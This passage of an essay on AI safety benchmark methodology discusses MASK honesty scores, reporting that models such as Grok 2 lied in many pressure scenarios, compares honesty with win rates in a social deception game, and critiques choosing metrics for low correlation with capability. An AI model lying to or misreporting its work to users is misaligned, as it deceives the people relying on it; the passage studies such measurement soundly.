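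The correlation of −0.60 with compute has an interval of roughly −0.80 to −0.28. The 27 models come from only five families, so the true uncertainty is greater.

MASK's strongest evidence comes from comparing models with equal accuracy. Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B are both about 72% accurate, but Grok lied in 63% of scenarios and Llama in 28%. Llama was openly honest only seven percentage points more often, so much of that gap comes from evasion or missing belief. On the leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82 when it reasoned before answering and 72 when it didn't. This comparison uses the same model, but Scale Labs doesn't report its accuracy in each mode.

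Prediction is the weakest item. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with their win rates as the impostor in a social deception game. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores but roughly average win rates, and the paper does not claim that MASK reliably predicts success. Winning also takes skill, so win rate is a poor test of honesty. A better test would be how often a model misreports its own work to a user, after controlling for accuracy.

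### The cost of aiming for a low correlation

Ren and colleagues recommend designing safety benchmarks to be uncorrelated with capability, although they acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Noise also lowers correlations, so a designer who chooses the metric with the lowest correlation may choose the least reliable one.

Luck has a similar effect when a designer tests many candidate metrics. If 20 metrics all have a true correlation of 0.50 with capability and the designer tests them on 26 models, the lowest observed correlation will typically be around 0.16, assuming independent errors. That is well below the 0.40 that Ren and colleagues treat as low. On a new set of models, the selected metric's correlation would probably be closer to 0.50.

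Choosing individual questions this way is even more damaging. Stronger models make fewer arithmetic slips, so a designer who deletes every question that stronger models do better on will delete the questions about arithmetic slips. The remaining questions might be about whether the trace uses numbered steps or avoids commas. Such a metric could be reliable and unrelated to capability, but it would not tell a student following the steps whether those steps are right.

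It is safer to choose among candidate metrics by their reliability, agreement with a second method and ability to predict a real outcome, and then to calculate the chosen metric's correlation with capability on models that were not used to choose it.
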